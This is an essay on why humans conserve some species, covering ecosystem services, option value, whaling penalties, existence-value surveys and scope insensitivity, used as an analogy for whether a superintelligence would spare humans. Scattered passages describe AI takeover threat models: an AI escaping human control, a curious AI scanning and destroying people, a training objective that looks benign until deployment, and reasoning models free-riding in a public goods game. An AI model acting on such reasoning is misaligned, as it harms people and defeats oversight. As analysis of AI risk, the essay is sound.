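*Ecosystem services* are the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as pollination, clean water and fertile soil. Whales help to move nutrients through the sea, and people pay to see them. Onofri and Nunes cite an estimate that whale watching earns $2.1 billion a year. In the costless version of Clark's model, such income has the same effect as a lower discount rate. If each living whale earns its owner 2% of its price every year, an owner with a discount rate of 5% behaves like one with a rate of 3% and keeps 20% of *K* instead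 of none.

One more whale in a remote part of the Southern Ocean adds almost nothing to whale-watching revenue, because tourists can watch the same few whales near a harbour repeatedly. The average revenue per whale is therefore misleading. It comes to about $1,500 a year across the roughly 1.4 million whales that Onofri and Nunes count. That compares well with the one-time profit from killing a whale, which they put at $13,000 for a minke whale and $85,000 for a fin whale.

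Many services have this pattern, which is why they protect some species and not others. A farmer needs the common bees that visit the crop, but would hardly notice the loss of a rare bee that visits one wild flower. A forest holds soil and filters water with or without gorillas, although gorillas spread seeds. A species' usefulness depends on what else could do the same job, and endangered animals are often too few to do much of it. Even so, harvest models set *u* too low. *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* criticizes the assumption that a tree is worth only its timber, and the broader assumption that other capital can always replace natural capital.

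*Option value* covers more species. It arises when a loss is irreversible and useful information may still arrive. *Aspects of Species Extinction* (Fisher 1987) considers this situation. Suppose that clearing a forest is worth 10 today, or 9 in a few years. A plant that grows only there has a 20% chance of proving to be worth 40 as a medicine, and is otherwise worthless. Keeping the forest forever has an expected value of 8, which is less than the value of clearing it today. Waiting until the plant has been tested is better than either, because the owner can then keep the forest if the plant works and clear it if not. The expected value of waiting is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9, or 15.2.

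Almost any unstudied species has some option value, but it is usually small, and it shrinks as the owner learns more. Once the owner has tested the species and found no use for it, the same reasoning favours clearing the forest. It may also favour storing seeds in a freezer over keeping the plants in the ground. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might need only genomes, brain scans and a few people.

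### The whaler who obeys the law

Suppose the owner of a whaling firm has no feeling for whales and could make a profit of $85,000 from a fin whale. If the firm has a one in ten chance of being caught, a fine of more than $850,000 makes the expected fine larger than the profit, so the firm doesn't hunt. The owner's restraint is purely instrumental. The firm spares the whales because of the fine and would hunt them again if the fine were removed.

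The people who demanded the fine may have had different reasons from the firm's. Many of them want whales to exist even though they will never see one, which economists call existence value. Through the fine, their *w* has become the firm's *c*. Someone who studied only the firm would conclude that whales survive because of penalties, while someone who studied only the voters would conclude that they survive because people value them. Each would be right about the group they studied, so a claim that humans spare a species for instrumental reasons is clearer if it specifies which humans.

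Some whaling rules began for economic reasons rather than out of concern for whales. The whaling nations first agreed on quotas after a glut of whale oil caused its price to collapse in the early 1930s. The International Whaling Commission later set its Antarctic limit in *blue whale units*, counting one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales because they yielded about as much oil. According to Wacker, this limited the supply of oil without reliably protecting any one species, and the Commission mainly served its members' economic interests. The regulators' own reasons for early limits were therefore partly instrumental too. The later moratorium fits that explanation less well, because by then campaigners were pressing for an end to whaling. Onofri and Nunes quote a conservative estimate that five anti-whaling organizations spent $25 million a year.

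Penalties also need someone to enforce them. Blue whales received full legal protection in 1965, but the sightings study estimates that whalers went on killing them at an unsustainable rate until 1972. The whaling nations began to exchange observers that year, after about a decade of demands for them. Governments can also opt out of the Commission's rules by formally objecting to them. Onofri and Nunes count 10,106 whales that Norway caught under such objections between 1986 and 2012, and 5,529 that Japan caught.

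A penalty for harming humans would deter an AI only if someone could impose it. A state can fine a whaling firm because it is stronger than the firm. Humans may be able to deter AI systems that still depend on human-run data centres, but a superintelligence that had escaped human control would have little to fear from human courts. Other AIs might be strong enough to punish it, and if some of them valued humans, they could protect us much as voters and coastguards protect whales. We would still need to explain why those AIs valued us.

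### Trade, avoidance and dependence

Some optimists argue from ecology that species live in some kind of peace much more often than they exterminate each other, and that greater ability would not change this, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack. For example, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents, perhaps because the monkeys make the rodents easier to find. Humans keep bees, which pollinate their crops. People could try to wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else, and they ignore most plankton.

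These examples mostly concern species that have little the stronger party wants. People avoid jellyfish because they have no use for the jellyfish's water. Where people want the land, as in a rainforest, their indifference has been deadly to the species living there, and the optimists concede this. Greater ability can lower *u* as well as *c*, because it makes the weaker party's services easier to replace. For example, a farmer with good pollinating robots has less reason to keep bees.

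In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the common argument that a superintelligence would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. She pointed out that ants could do a great deal for us, such as cleaning places we cannot reach or keeping other insects away. We don't hire them because we cannot explain what we want or reach an agreement with them. An AI could talk to us, so the comparison with ants gives no reason to expect it to refuse our services.

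Grace is right about the ants, but being able to trade does not guarantee that we would survive. Under the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading, even if one of them is better at everything. It does not follow that the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking the other's land, or that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Horses understood their work well enough and were fed in return, yet their numbers fell steeply once tractors and lorries could do the same jobs for less, even though horses pulled carts as well as before. If an AI could replace a human worker with a machine that used less energy, our ability to negotiate would not raise the value of the work.

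James Lovelock, who proposed that life helps regulate the Earth's climate, described a stronger kind of dependence in his 2019 book *Novacene*. He expected electronic beings that think far faster than humans, and thought they too would need a cool planet, because overheating would destroy them as well as us. He argued that they would need living things to keep the Earth cool, and so would join us in preserving them.

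If Lovelock is right that machines would fail on a much hotter Earth, they would need a cool planet, and life is only one way to keep it cool. They might instead use sunshades in orbit or move somewhere colder. Even if they relied on life, climate regulation, like other ecosystem services, would give them a reason to protect only the species that provide it. For the cooling Lovelock had in mind, those are mostly plants and microbes. A machine that protected forests and plankton for this purpose might see eight billion people as a problem, because their power stations warm the planet.

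### Would an AI find humans interesting?

When Elon Musk introduced xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would favour humans because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He has often made the point by comparing people with rocks, and has said that Earth is far more interesting than Mars. On this view, humans would have a high *u* in the sparing condition because they would be useful to the AI as a source of information.

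The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". He argued that an AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also satisfy its curiosity and move on, as scientists did when they built colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Alexander thought a curious superintelligence would probably scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and study simulations that needed few resources.

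Medical researchers valued chimpanzees for their resemblance to humans, so they kept them in laboratories and infected them with human diseases. The chimpanzees' usefulness gave researchers a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free in a forest.

An AI could find humans more interesting than rocks and still find something else more interesting than humans. Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility with Musk in their 2026 conversation, and Alexander imagined a curious AI that studied humans for a thousand years and then replaced them with intelligent lizard-people. Curiosity would protect us best if human history were too intricate to simulate and interference would spoil it, because an AI might then prefer to watch from a distance. Musk's argument depends on something like this being true, and on human history staying interesting.

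Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to train for the right kind of curiosity. A system rewarded for exploring might develop the goal of knowing everything about the solar system, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. Or it might judge how interesting something is by its complexity and favor random noise over people. Either system could behave well in training, where it would have no chance to empty the solar system or replace people with noise.

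### Language models with a shared fishery

Researchers have tested whether AI agents will limit their use of a resource they need later. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents run by language models share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and then they discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if less than 5 tons remain. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river that factories pollute.

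From a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month forever. In Clark's terms, the fish grow at 100% a month, far above any ordinary discount rate, so even completely selfish owners would conserve them if they acted together. Most of the models nevertheless emptied the lake. Only the most powerful ones sustained the fish with any reliability, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Piatti and colleagues traced most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group over time. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

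In a 2025 replication, Pedro Curvo and colleagues confirmed that large models could sustain the resource with or without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models also led the weaker ones to fish more sustainably. These results suggest that better planning makes agents better at conserving what they can use. They are not evidence about *w*, since the fish are only numbers and an agent has no reason to save them except to catch them later.

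Greater ability does not always lead to cooperation, though. Another 2025 experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning* by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, had language models play a public goods game, in which each player gains by letting the others contribute to a common pot. Players could choose a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without such a system. Some ordinary models cooperated consistently, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem before they answer, often left the others to contribute. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these. But the contrast with the lake makes sense, because skill at planning also helps an agent notice when it can gain by relying on others' contributions.

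## Evidence that people value species for their own sake

A law-abiding whaling firm spares whales because voters support the law, and many of those voters will never see a whale or earn anything from one. Their motive looks like *w*, the remaining term in the sparing condition, which is the weight an agent gives a species for its own sake. If a woman would give up as much as $50 to keep a species of frog in existence, though the frog does nothing for her and nobody would blame her for letting it go, her *w* for the frog is $50. She might call her motive love, duty or admiration, and it counts towards *w* as long as it doesn't depend on anything she expects to get from the frog.

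### A claim in ethics and a claim in psychology

The claim that gorillas have intrinsic value can be ethical, meaning that gorillas would matter even if no human cared about them, or psychological, meaning that many humans want gorillas to exist, and not only for the benefits gorillas bring them. The sparing condition needs only the psychological claim, because an agent acts on the value it actually places on things, whether or not that value is right. People who love beetles would protect them even if they doubted that anything has objective value, and a sound proof that beetles have such value would not stop a developer unless it made him care about them.

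The Australian philosopher Richard Routley intended the best-known argument on the subject as a point about ethics. In 1973 he imagined the last man on Earth, who has survived the collapse of the world system and sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) explains that Routley was attacking a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man does not violate this principle, but Routley thought he plainly acts wrongly, so the principle must be mistaken. *The ethics of species extinctions* (2023) quotes a passage in which Routley applied the same reasoning to whaling. He argued that the principle permits whalers to wipe out the blue whale, because they may upset people but do not harm anyone in the sense the principle requires.

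Lamb points out that Routley's first version of the case did not say that living things have intrinsic value. It does rule out the obvious alternative, that plants and animals matter only for their use to humans, since no humans will be left to use them. G. E. Moore had posed a similar case in 1903, asking readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. By 1912 he had changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

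Moore's retreat is a problem for anyone who treats the intuition as proof that nature has value. It matters less to the claim that people value species for their own sake, which depends on how many people share the intuition and why they have it.

### Asking the public

In *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings*, Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022) presented a version of Routley's case to 1,508 adults, matched to Singapore's population by age, gender, race, income and region. In their story, a war kills every human but one. Shortly before dying, the survivor switches on a device that destroys all life on Earth 1,000 months later. Half the story's readers, chosen at random, read that humans had depended on nature before the war, and the other half read that humans had no longer depended on it. Everyone rated how wrong the survivor's act was, from one to seven.

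The two versions tested whether people condemn the act because of humanity's relationship with nature. If they do, they should condemn it less when that relationship has already ended. Participants also rated statements such as "I find spirituality in nature" and "Sentient organisms are valuable in themselves, independent of anything else". The belief that sentient beings have value in themselves was the best predictor of a sense of duty towards nature. Lan and colleagues had expected feelings of relationship with whole ecosystems to be among the two best predictors.

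This is good evidence that people care about other creatures apart from their use to humans, but they may care about the animals and not the species. The device kills every creature alive at the time. Someone who valued the species would also object if gorillas died out peacefully because too few were born, but someone who objected only to the killing would not. The study's test of intrinsic value is also stricter than it needs to be. Lan and colleagues counted a value as intrinsic only if it was independent of the thing's relations to anything else, but a person can cherish chimpanzees for their own sake *because* they are our closest relatives, much as people cherish a grandparent's old hammer. Some of the answers classified under relationships may therefore also belong to *w*.

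Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, came closer to separating the value people place on species from their concern about suffering. They asked 98 people online how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, presented in pairs: a sea turtle and turtle meat, a 200-year-old forest and a new pine plantation, a Picasso and a print of it. The things an earlier group had judged valuable in their own right scored 5.79 out of 7 on average, and their useful counterparts 3.64. A gap remained after controlling for how much pain people thought each thing would feel and how much its loss would matter to others. Participants had just read a definition of intrinsic value, which may have influenced their answers. Still, over five studies, Bastian and colleagues found that people think it wrong to harm things that are beautiful,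 sacred, rare or old, and that usefulness and price do not fully explain this. Of these qualities, rarity is the best evidence that people value species for reasons other than suffering, because a rare turtle suffers no more than a common one.

Many of the questions in ordinary opinion surveys are poor, even though such surveys seem more direct. In *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom of or anathema to conservation*, Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015) examined 42 statements that researchers had used to sort people into those who value nature only for human purposes and those who do not. Most could put a person in the wrong group. For example, someone who cared only about human welfare could still say "It makes me sad to see natural environments destroyed". A better statement is that wildlife have inherent value, above and beyond their utility to people. Vucetich and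 colleagues report that a large majority believe some part of nature has intrinsic value, based on answers to the better kind of question in a survey representing more than 2,700 households in Ohio.

A much larger American survey's results were less one-sided. It reached nearly 45,000 people in all 50 states in 2018, according to Ohio State University. About 35% were "mutualists", who see wild animals as fellow members of a community and deserving of care, and 28% were "traditionalists", who think animals are there for people to use and manage. In California the share of traditionalists fell from 28% to 18% between 2004 and 2018, while in North Dakota it stayed the same. So *w* varies from state to state and can change within fifteen years.

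### What people would pay for a distant coast

People can tell an interviewer that wildlife has inherent value without giving anything up, so economists prefer to ask what they would give up for it. This interest goes back to John Krutilla's 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". In a passage that Banzhaf (2017) quotes, Krutilla wrote that the survival of a scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". Economists came to call this *existence value*, and many voters saw this kind of value in distant whales. Market prices barely reflect it, because people can be glad that Alaska is there without buying anything. Economists usually measure it by *contingent valuation*, in which researchers describe a plan and ask people whether they would pay a stated price for it.

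The study that made the method famous and contentious followed the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, which released 11 million gallons of oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the survey they carried out for the State of Alaska as it prepared to sue. Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews of about 40 minutes each, with 75.2% of eligible households taking part. They described the damage and a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound, which would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a single tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random.

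At a cost of $10, 67% would have voted for it, and at $120, 34% would have. The median household was willing to pay about $30, which comes to $2.8 billion across all English-speaking households. Another estimate put the value of the recreation lost in the Sound at about $4 million.

Part of the $30 could be ordinary use value, because a third of the respondents thought they were at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska. In the equation Carson and colleagues fitted to the answers, likely visitors offered about 27% more than otherwise similar people. Removing that premium lowers the median only to about $28.

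Interviewers told respondents that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction and that the populations would recover in three to five years. The researchers included this assurance because people in early discussion groups had cared about extinction. The $30 is therefore what people said they would pay to protect seabirds, mammals and clean beaches, not to save any species, for which they might well have offered more. Nobody actually had to pay the tax. People's offers in such surveys also often barely rise with the number of animals saved, so the figure is better evidence that *w* is above zero than of how large it is.

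### Soulé, Norton and a fish that nobody could use

Conservation costs money, but the spending alone doesn't show why people conserve species, because one policy can serve several motives and people who work in conservation disagree about theirs. Soulé (1985), which set out the principles of the new field of conservation biology, included the postulate that "biotic diversity has intrinsic value, irrespective of its instrumental or utilitarian value". This is an ethical postulate, not a finding, but it is clear evidence of what motivated the field's founders. The preamble to the United Nations' 1992 biodiversity convention lists both the intrinsic value of biological diversity and its economic, scientific and recreational value, so a government could sign for either reason or both.

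The philosopher Bryan Norton thinks that people's reasons for protecting nature matter little in practice. In *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), he states his *convergence hypothesis*, that anyone who takes into account the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable believer in nature's intrinsic value can also accept. Besides timber and tourism, these human values include the way nature changes what people want. Paddling through a swamp, for example, may change someone's views about draining it. Holmes Rolston, who holds that species are valuable in themselves, answered in *Converging versus reconstituting environmental ethics* that Norton keeps enlarging human interests until they coincide with what his opponents already wanted, and so wins "only by moving the goal posts". According to Norton's *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the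 Semantics of 'Love'* (2008), Katie McShane accepts the convergence but still thinks it better to value nature for its own sake.

If Norton is right, most conservation is weak evidence about *w*. A government that cared only about humans, but took a broad view of what is good for them, would fund the same national parks as a government that valued gorillas for their own sake. To tell the two apart, we need a species that is expensive to save and does people almost no good. Vucetich and colleagues suggest that rare species are often like this. A rare species contributes little to human welfare because there is so little of it, and the slim chance that it will prove useful would usually be worth less than the profit from its habitat.

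The Devil's Hole pupfish is about an inch long and lives in the wild only in a single flooded cavern in the Nevada desert. Nobody eats it or fishes for it. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* describes how Edwin Pister, a biologist at the California Department of Fish and Game, fought for the desert fishes when farm businesses began pumping out the groundwater. He and his allies took the pupfish's case to the US Supreme Court and won. In 1976 the Court upheld limits on pumping to keep the fish's spawning shelf under water. Its opinion describes the ranch on the losing side as an investment of more than $7 million with over 80 employees. The federal government has since spent about $4.5 million building a replica of the pool as a refuge for a second population.

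People often asked Pister what good the fish was, including colleagues whose job was to supply anglers with game fish. He eventually began to answer, "What good are you?"

The judges could protect the pupfish without agreeing with Pister, because they held that President Truman had reserved enough water to preserve the cavern when he made it part of a national monument in 1952. His proclamation mentioned the fish's scientific importance, so a follower of Norton could fairly say that the law protected a source of knowledge. That explains the proclamation better than it explains Pister, who could have studied the fish in tanks and let the ranch have its water. Even so, the case shows a high *w* in only a few determined people. Most Americans had never heard of the pupfish, and its protection depended on a document that Truman had signed a generation earlier.

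### Which species people care about

*Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. The projects received $1.93 billion (University of Hong Kong, *Who Gets the Lion's Share*, 2025). Vertebrates received 83% of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, and fungi and algae together less than 0.2% (Science Media Centre Spain, *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species*, 2025).

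The money is just as uneven among vertebrates. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species as larger animals take lion's share*, birds and mammals received 85% of the money for vertebrates and amphibians received 2.8%, although amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species. The seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, leaving very little for more than a thousand threatened lizards and snakes. Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while 29% of it went to species that are not in danger.

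This pattern fits an attachment to animals that are big, beautiful or familiar. The ecologist Andy Green, commenting for the Science Media Centre, picks out primates, elephants, and species that look like our pets, such as tigers and wolves. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (2023) reports a study of US federal spending under the Endangered Species Act, which found that internet interest in a species affected its funding more than the government's own priority ranking did. Usefulness is a poor explanation for the pattern, because fungi break down dead wood and insects pollinate crops, yet both are near the bottom of the list. The pattern is equally hard to explain by a belief that every species has intrinsic value, which would send far more money to frogs.

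The figures somewhat exaggerate the neglect because Guénard and colleagues did not count habitat protection, and a reserve for elephants also shelters the frogs that live in it. Part of the reason elephants attract support is *u*, since tourists pay to see them and a charity may put one on its posters to raise funds for less glamorous animals. But the posters work only because donors care about elephants.

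In the sparing condition, *w* is large for a few dozen kinds of animal and close to zero for most others. For example, two forests might each yield a net gain of 5 if cleared and bring in 1 if left standing. If people value the gorillas in one forest at 6 and the frogs in the other at 0.5, they will spare the gorillas' forest and clear the frogs'. Many threatened amphibians are now in the same position as these frogs.

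### Pleasure, reputation and moral satisfaction

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that people protect species to benefit themselves. Dana (2019), in *Existence Value and Federal Preservation Regulation*, seems at first to agree, because he describes existence value in terms of well-being. He writes that some Americans are worse off when a natural resource disappears from a state where they do not live. They may therefore protect a distant forest to spare themselves the pain of losing it.

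But the loss hurts them because they already wanted the forest to exist, as Dana also explains. Someone without that wish would feel nothing on reading that the forest had been destroyed. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, gave the same reply to people who held that all action is selfish. He argued that we get pleasure from satisfying a desire only if we first desire something other than the pleasure.

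We can also ask what would satisfy the person. Suppose a donor is offered two deals at the same price. In the first, the whales survive, but she will hear that they died out. In the second, they die out, but she will hear that they are thriving and won't remember having chosen. A donor who wants only the pleasant feeling should take the second deal, so one who takes the first wants the whales themselves to survive. The sceptic's question matters to the sparing condition because, as Vucetich and colleagues note, something with only instrumental value can in principle be replaced by something else that does the job. If what people want from whales is a feeling, a good film or a comforting lie could supply it, and what looked like *w* would actually be *u*.

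Nobody has run that experiment, but the *Exxon Valdez* survey comes close to part of it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who make such offers are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having supported a good cause. If that feeling came from the giving alone, the offers should not have depended much on whether people thought the escort ships would work. But by Carson and colleagues' equation, respondents who thought the ships would prevent only some of the damage offered about 58% less than those who expected them to prevent a great deal of it, and those who thought the ships would do no good offered about 83% less. So people were not paying just to feel generous, though they may have been paying to believe that they had helped, which the survey cannot distinguish from wanting to help.

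Reputation is a more serious worry for this survey, because respondents had to answer a stranger in their home. To make refusal easier, the interviewers read out good reasons to vote against the plan before asking for a vote, such as having more important uses for the money, and 59% of those asked to pay $120 voted against it. Reputation surely explains some real conservation too, including gifts from companies that want to look green. But a company gains by protecting tigers only if its customers approve, and if they approve merely to impress one another, somebody must still be impressed. A society could in theory keep up a taste for tigers that no one privately shared, but this seems unlikely, because people watch wildlife films even when they are alone.

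Another kind of hidden motive leaves *w* unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes what it calls cynical anthropocentrism, the view that humans should learn to value nature for its own sake because they will then take better care of what they depend on. For that reason, a teacher might bring up a pupil to love forests. The pupil would still love them for their own sake, and would not stop on hearing that a particular forest was of no use.

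### Is the explanation circular?

Saying that humans spare gorillas because they value them explains nothing if the only evidence that humans value gorillas is that they spare them. The sparing condition makes this mistake easy. In the earlier example, where the forest survived only if people valued its gorillas at 5 or more, we could assign a *w* of at least 5 to anyone who left it standing and a lower *w* to anyone who cleared it. If we always choose *w* to fit what people did, no behaviour could count against the explanation.

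The sceptic can make the same circular argument in the opposite direction, by calling every motive self-interested because it belongs to the person who has it. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley objected to a similar attempt in ethics to make human-centred value true by definition. They argued that words like "value" already have a meaning, and that ordinary usage doesn't confine them to human concerns. Whether people would give up something for a useless fish is a question of fact that neither definition can settle.

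The argument is circular unless *w* is measured without looking at which species people spare, and several of the studies measure it that way. The Singaporeans who judged the last human were not sparing anything, and they could have answered that the act was harmless. The Americans who voted on the escort ships could have ignored both the price and the ships' chances of success. An animal's popularity on the internet is separate from federal budgets and still helps predict them, although causation may run both ways, since a well-funded campaign can make an animal famous.

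The most awkward result comes from a survey in Ohio, where Vucetich and colleagues found that belief in nature's intrinsic value had almost no connection with whether people hunted, fished or watched wildlife. Every correlation was below 0.17, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The belief also made little difference to whether people would leave a troublesome bear alone, and no detectable difference when the bear had broken into several homes and done serious damage.

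Stated values would be useless as evidence about *w* if they had no effect on choices. But a belief that hunters and birdwatchers share could affect the choices of both groups without predicting which group someone belongs to. And a householder whose kitchen a bear has wrecked has enough to gain from its death to outweigh a real but modest concern for bears. The survey measured only whether *w* was above zero, whereas the decision depends on how large it is. A proper test would measure how much people value particular species, then check whether they spare those species when the gains and losses are known. In 2015, Vucetich and colleagues found little research even on the simpler question of how such beliefs affect what people do about conservation.

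## Whether humans are consistent maximizers at all

In the Ohio survey, people's beliefs about the value of nature hardly predicted what they would do about a troublesome bear. Perhaps many people have no settled values. They may want both land and gorillas without ever having worked out how much of one they would give up for the other, and some gorillas may survive for that reason. If so, conservation is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a superintelligence would work out the tradeoff.

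People who take this view tend to say that humans are not coherent resource maximizers. They could mean that humans have no single consistent ranking of outcomes, that humans do not always want more resources, or that humans care about what they destroy to get resources. Only the lack of a consistent ranking is incoherence, and conservation is not evidence of it.

### Timber and forest

Suppose a landowner has 100 hectares of forest. If she cuts *x* hectares and keeps the rest, she scores the result as

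3 ln(*x*) + ln(100 − *x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further hectare of either good adds less than the one before. Her best plan is to cut 75 hectares and keep 25. At that point another hectare of timber would add 3/75, or 0.04, to her score, and the lost hectare of forest would subtract 1/25, which is also 0.04.

She is coherent, because one formula ranks every way of dividing the land. More land would always make her better off, so she has a reason to trade, lobby or fight for it, as instrumental convergence predicts. With another 100 hectares, she would cut 150 in total and keep 50. She leaves a quarter of the forest standing because she gives weight to what she would lose by cutting it. Without that weight, her score would be 3 ln(*x*) and she would cut all 100 hectares, making her a resource maximizer who is just as coherent as before.

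A neighbour might not care about forests and still leave 60 hectares standing because he only has a use for 40 hectares of timber. He is coherent too, and his forest is safe until he thinks of another use for it. An incoherent owner who prefers cattle to pine in spring and pine to cattle in autumn could clear the whole forest to make room for both.

Inconsistency also gives little protection over long periods, because people can clear a forest in a season and may never get it back. Suppose a government wants the land under a reserve but is so erratic that it has only a one in ten chance of taking it in any year. The reserve has a 90% chance of lasting one year but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. If a reserve outlives several governments, probably either somebody wants it there or something deters the people who don't.

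### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Better evidence of inconsistency comes from the surveys that economists use to measure existence value. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine contingent valuation, the survey method that Alaska was preparing to use against the company. A team member had read in a newspaper that waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of North America, had killed more birds than the spill. So the team asked three separate groups what they would pay for a plan to protect migrating waterfowl (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000.

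The average offers usually quoted are $80, $78 and $88. People offered only a tenth more for a hundred times as many birds, so the price per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Economists call this *scope insensitivity*. Desvousges had expected the method to pass such a simple test, and later wrote that the result came "much to my surprise".

A person who really valued things this way would be inconsistent. Suppose a household would pay $80 to save any one of ten valleys, and also $80 to save all ten together, while clearing a valley would earn it $50. The household would keep all ten valleys, giving up $500, if asked about them one at a time, but would clear them all for the same $500 if asked about them together. No consistent ranking of outcomes can produce both choices.

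Kahneman and Knetsch's idea of moral satisfaction would explain why the answers barely change with the number of birds. If the $80 buys the feeling of having helped, saving 2,000 birds may provide that feeling as well as saving 200,000 does. Most of the $80 would then reflect the value of the feeling rather than *w*, the weight people give the birds for the birds' own sake.

But a consistent person could also give nearly the same answer to all three questions. Millions of ducks and geese use the flyway, so someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than each duck would see no threat in any of the three figures. Someone who knows nothing about ducks might take a small number as a sign of rarity, since people seldom raise money for 2,000 animals of a common kind. Similar answers are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people value individual birds than against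 the idea that they value species. This defence is weaker for the team's other experiment, in which people also offered similar amounts for a plan to prevent small oil spills and a plan to prevent all oil spills.

Limited budgets are a weaker explanation. A commenter on the forum post *Scope insensitivity* points out that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans cannot pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000, however much they value swans. This explains why offers cannot rise in proportion to the number of birds, but not why offers stayed at about $80 when the number rose from 2,000 to 20,000, since most people could have afforded another ten dollars.

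No respondent contradicted herself, either, because each saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, makes this point in his foreword to the 2010 edition. Shoppers can compare the small jar with the large one, but people in this kind of survey price the small jar without knowing that a large one exists. Boyle reports that people distinguish better between small and large benefits in choice experiments, where they see several options side by side, though the resulting estimates may also exceed what people would really pay by a wider margin. He also says that Exxon did not pressure the team over what to study, although the company stood to gain if the method failed.

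Official advisers in the United States responded in 1993 by requiring a scope test of any such survey, and later surveys have done better. *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) describes one with 3,646 respondents, which put the value of preventing another spill like the one in the Gulf of Mexico at $17.2 billion or more. Respondents randomly assigned to read about a larger set of injuries offered somewhat more than those assigned a smaller set. Norwegian households offered 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large oil spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one, but their offers did not differ reliably between any other pair of spill sizes. Their answers became more sensitive to size once the researchers accounted for how likely each person thought the plan was to work.

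Economists still argue about the stricter *adding-up test*, which people pass if their offers for the parts of a plan sum to their offer for the whole. The offers for the ten valleys failed this test. Whitehead (2024) admits a mistake in his criticism of one such test by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, but says correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged. People's offers generally seem to rise with scale, but far less than in proportion. A coherent person's offers need not rise in proportion, so this is moderate evidence of inconsistency and weak evidence that people don't care about species.

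### A country is not one agent

The people who guard gorillas and the people who clear forest for palm oil are mostly different people. When we say that humanity does both, we combine the aims of different groups, and these can be inconsistent together even if each group's own aims are consistent.

Suppose a parliament of three equally sized parties must decide what to do with a forest. The Greens rank a reserve first, then logging, then farmland. The Foresters rank logging first, then farmland, then a reserve. The Farmers rank farmland first, then a reserve, then logging. Majorities then prefer the reserve to logging, logging to farmland, and farmland to the reserve, so the parliament has circular preferences although no party does.

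Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses the same kind of vote on a company board. He adds that a democracy's choices can cycle over several elections, as one government replaces another. Companies and states face fierce competition, and many successful ones still decide in these ways, so either the cycling does little harm or the benefits of majority rule outweigh the harm.

Conflict between people can also produce more conservation than a single agent weighing everyone's interests would choose. Suppose that clearing a valley would earn each of 100 citizens $30, and that ten of them value its frogs at $200 each while the other ninety do not care. The total gain of $3,000 exceeds the $2,000 loss, so an agent that added up the citizens' interests would clear the valley. But each frog lover has a net $170 at stake, enough to pay for lawyers, while each opponent has only $30. The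 frog lovers may well win, as Edwin Pister and his allies did for the pupfish. In other places, a small logging lobby beats a large, mildly sympathetic public for the same reason. Actual conservation can therefore be higher or lower than people's combined values would justify. If an AI system consisted of a single agent, or of many copies with identical values, it would contain no determined minority to oppose the majority.

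### The owner who pays to stand still

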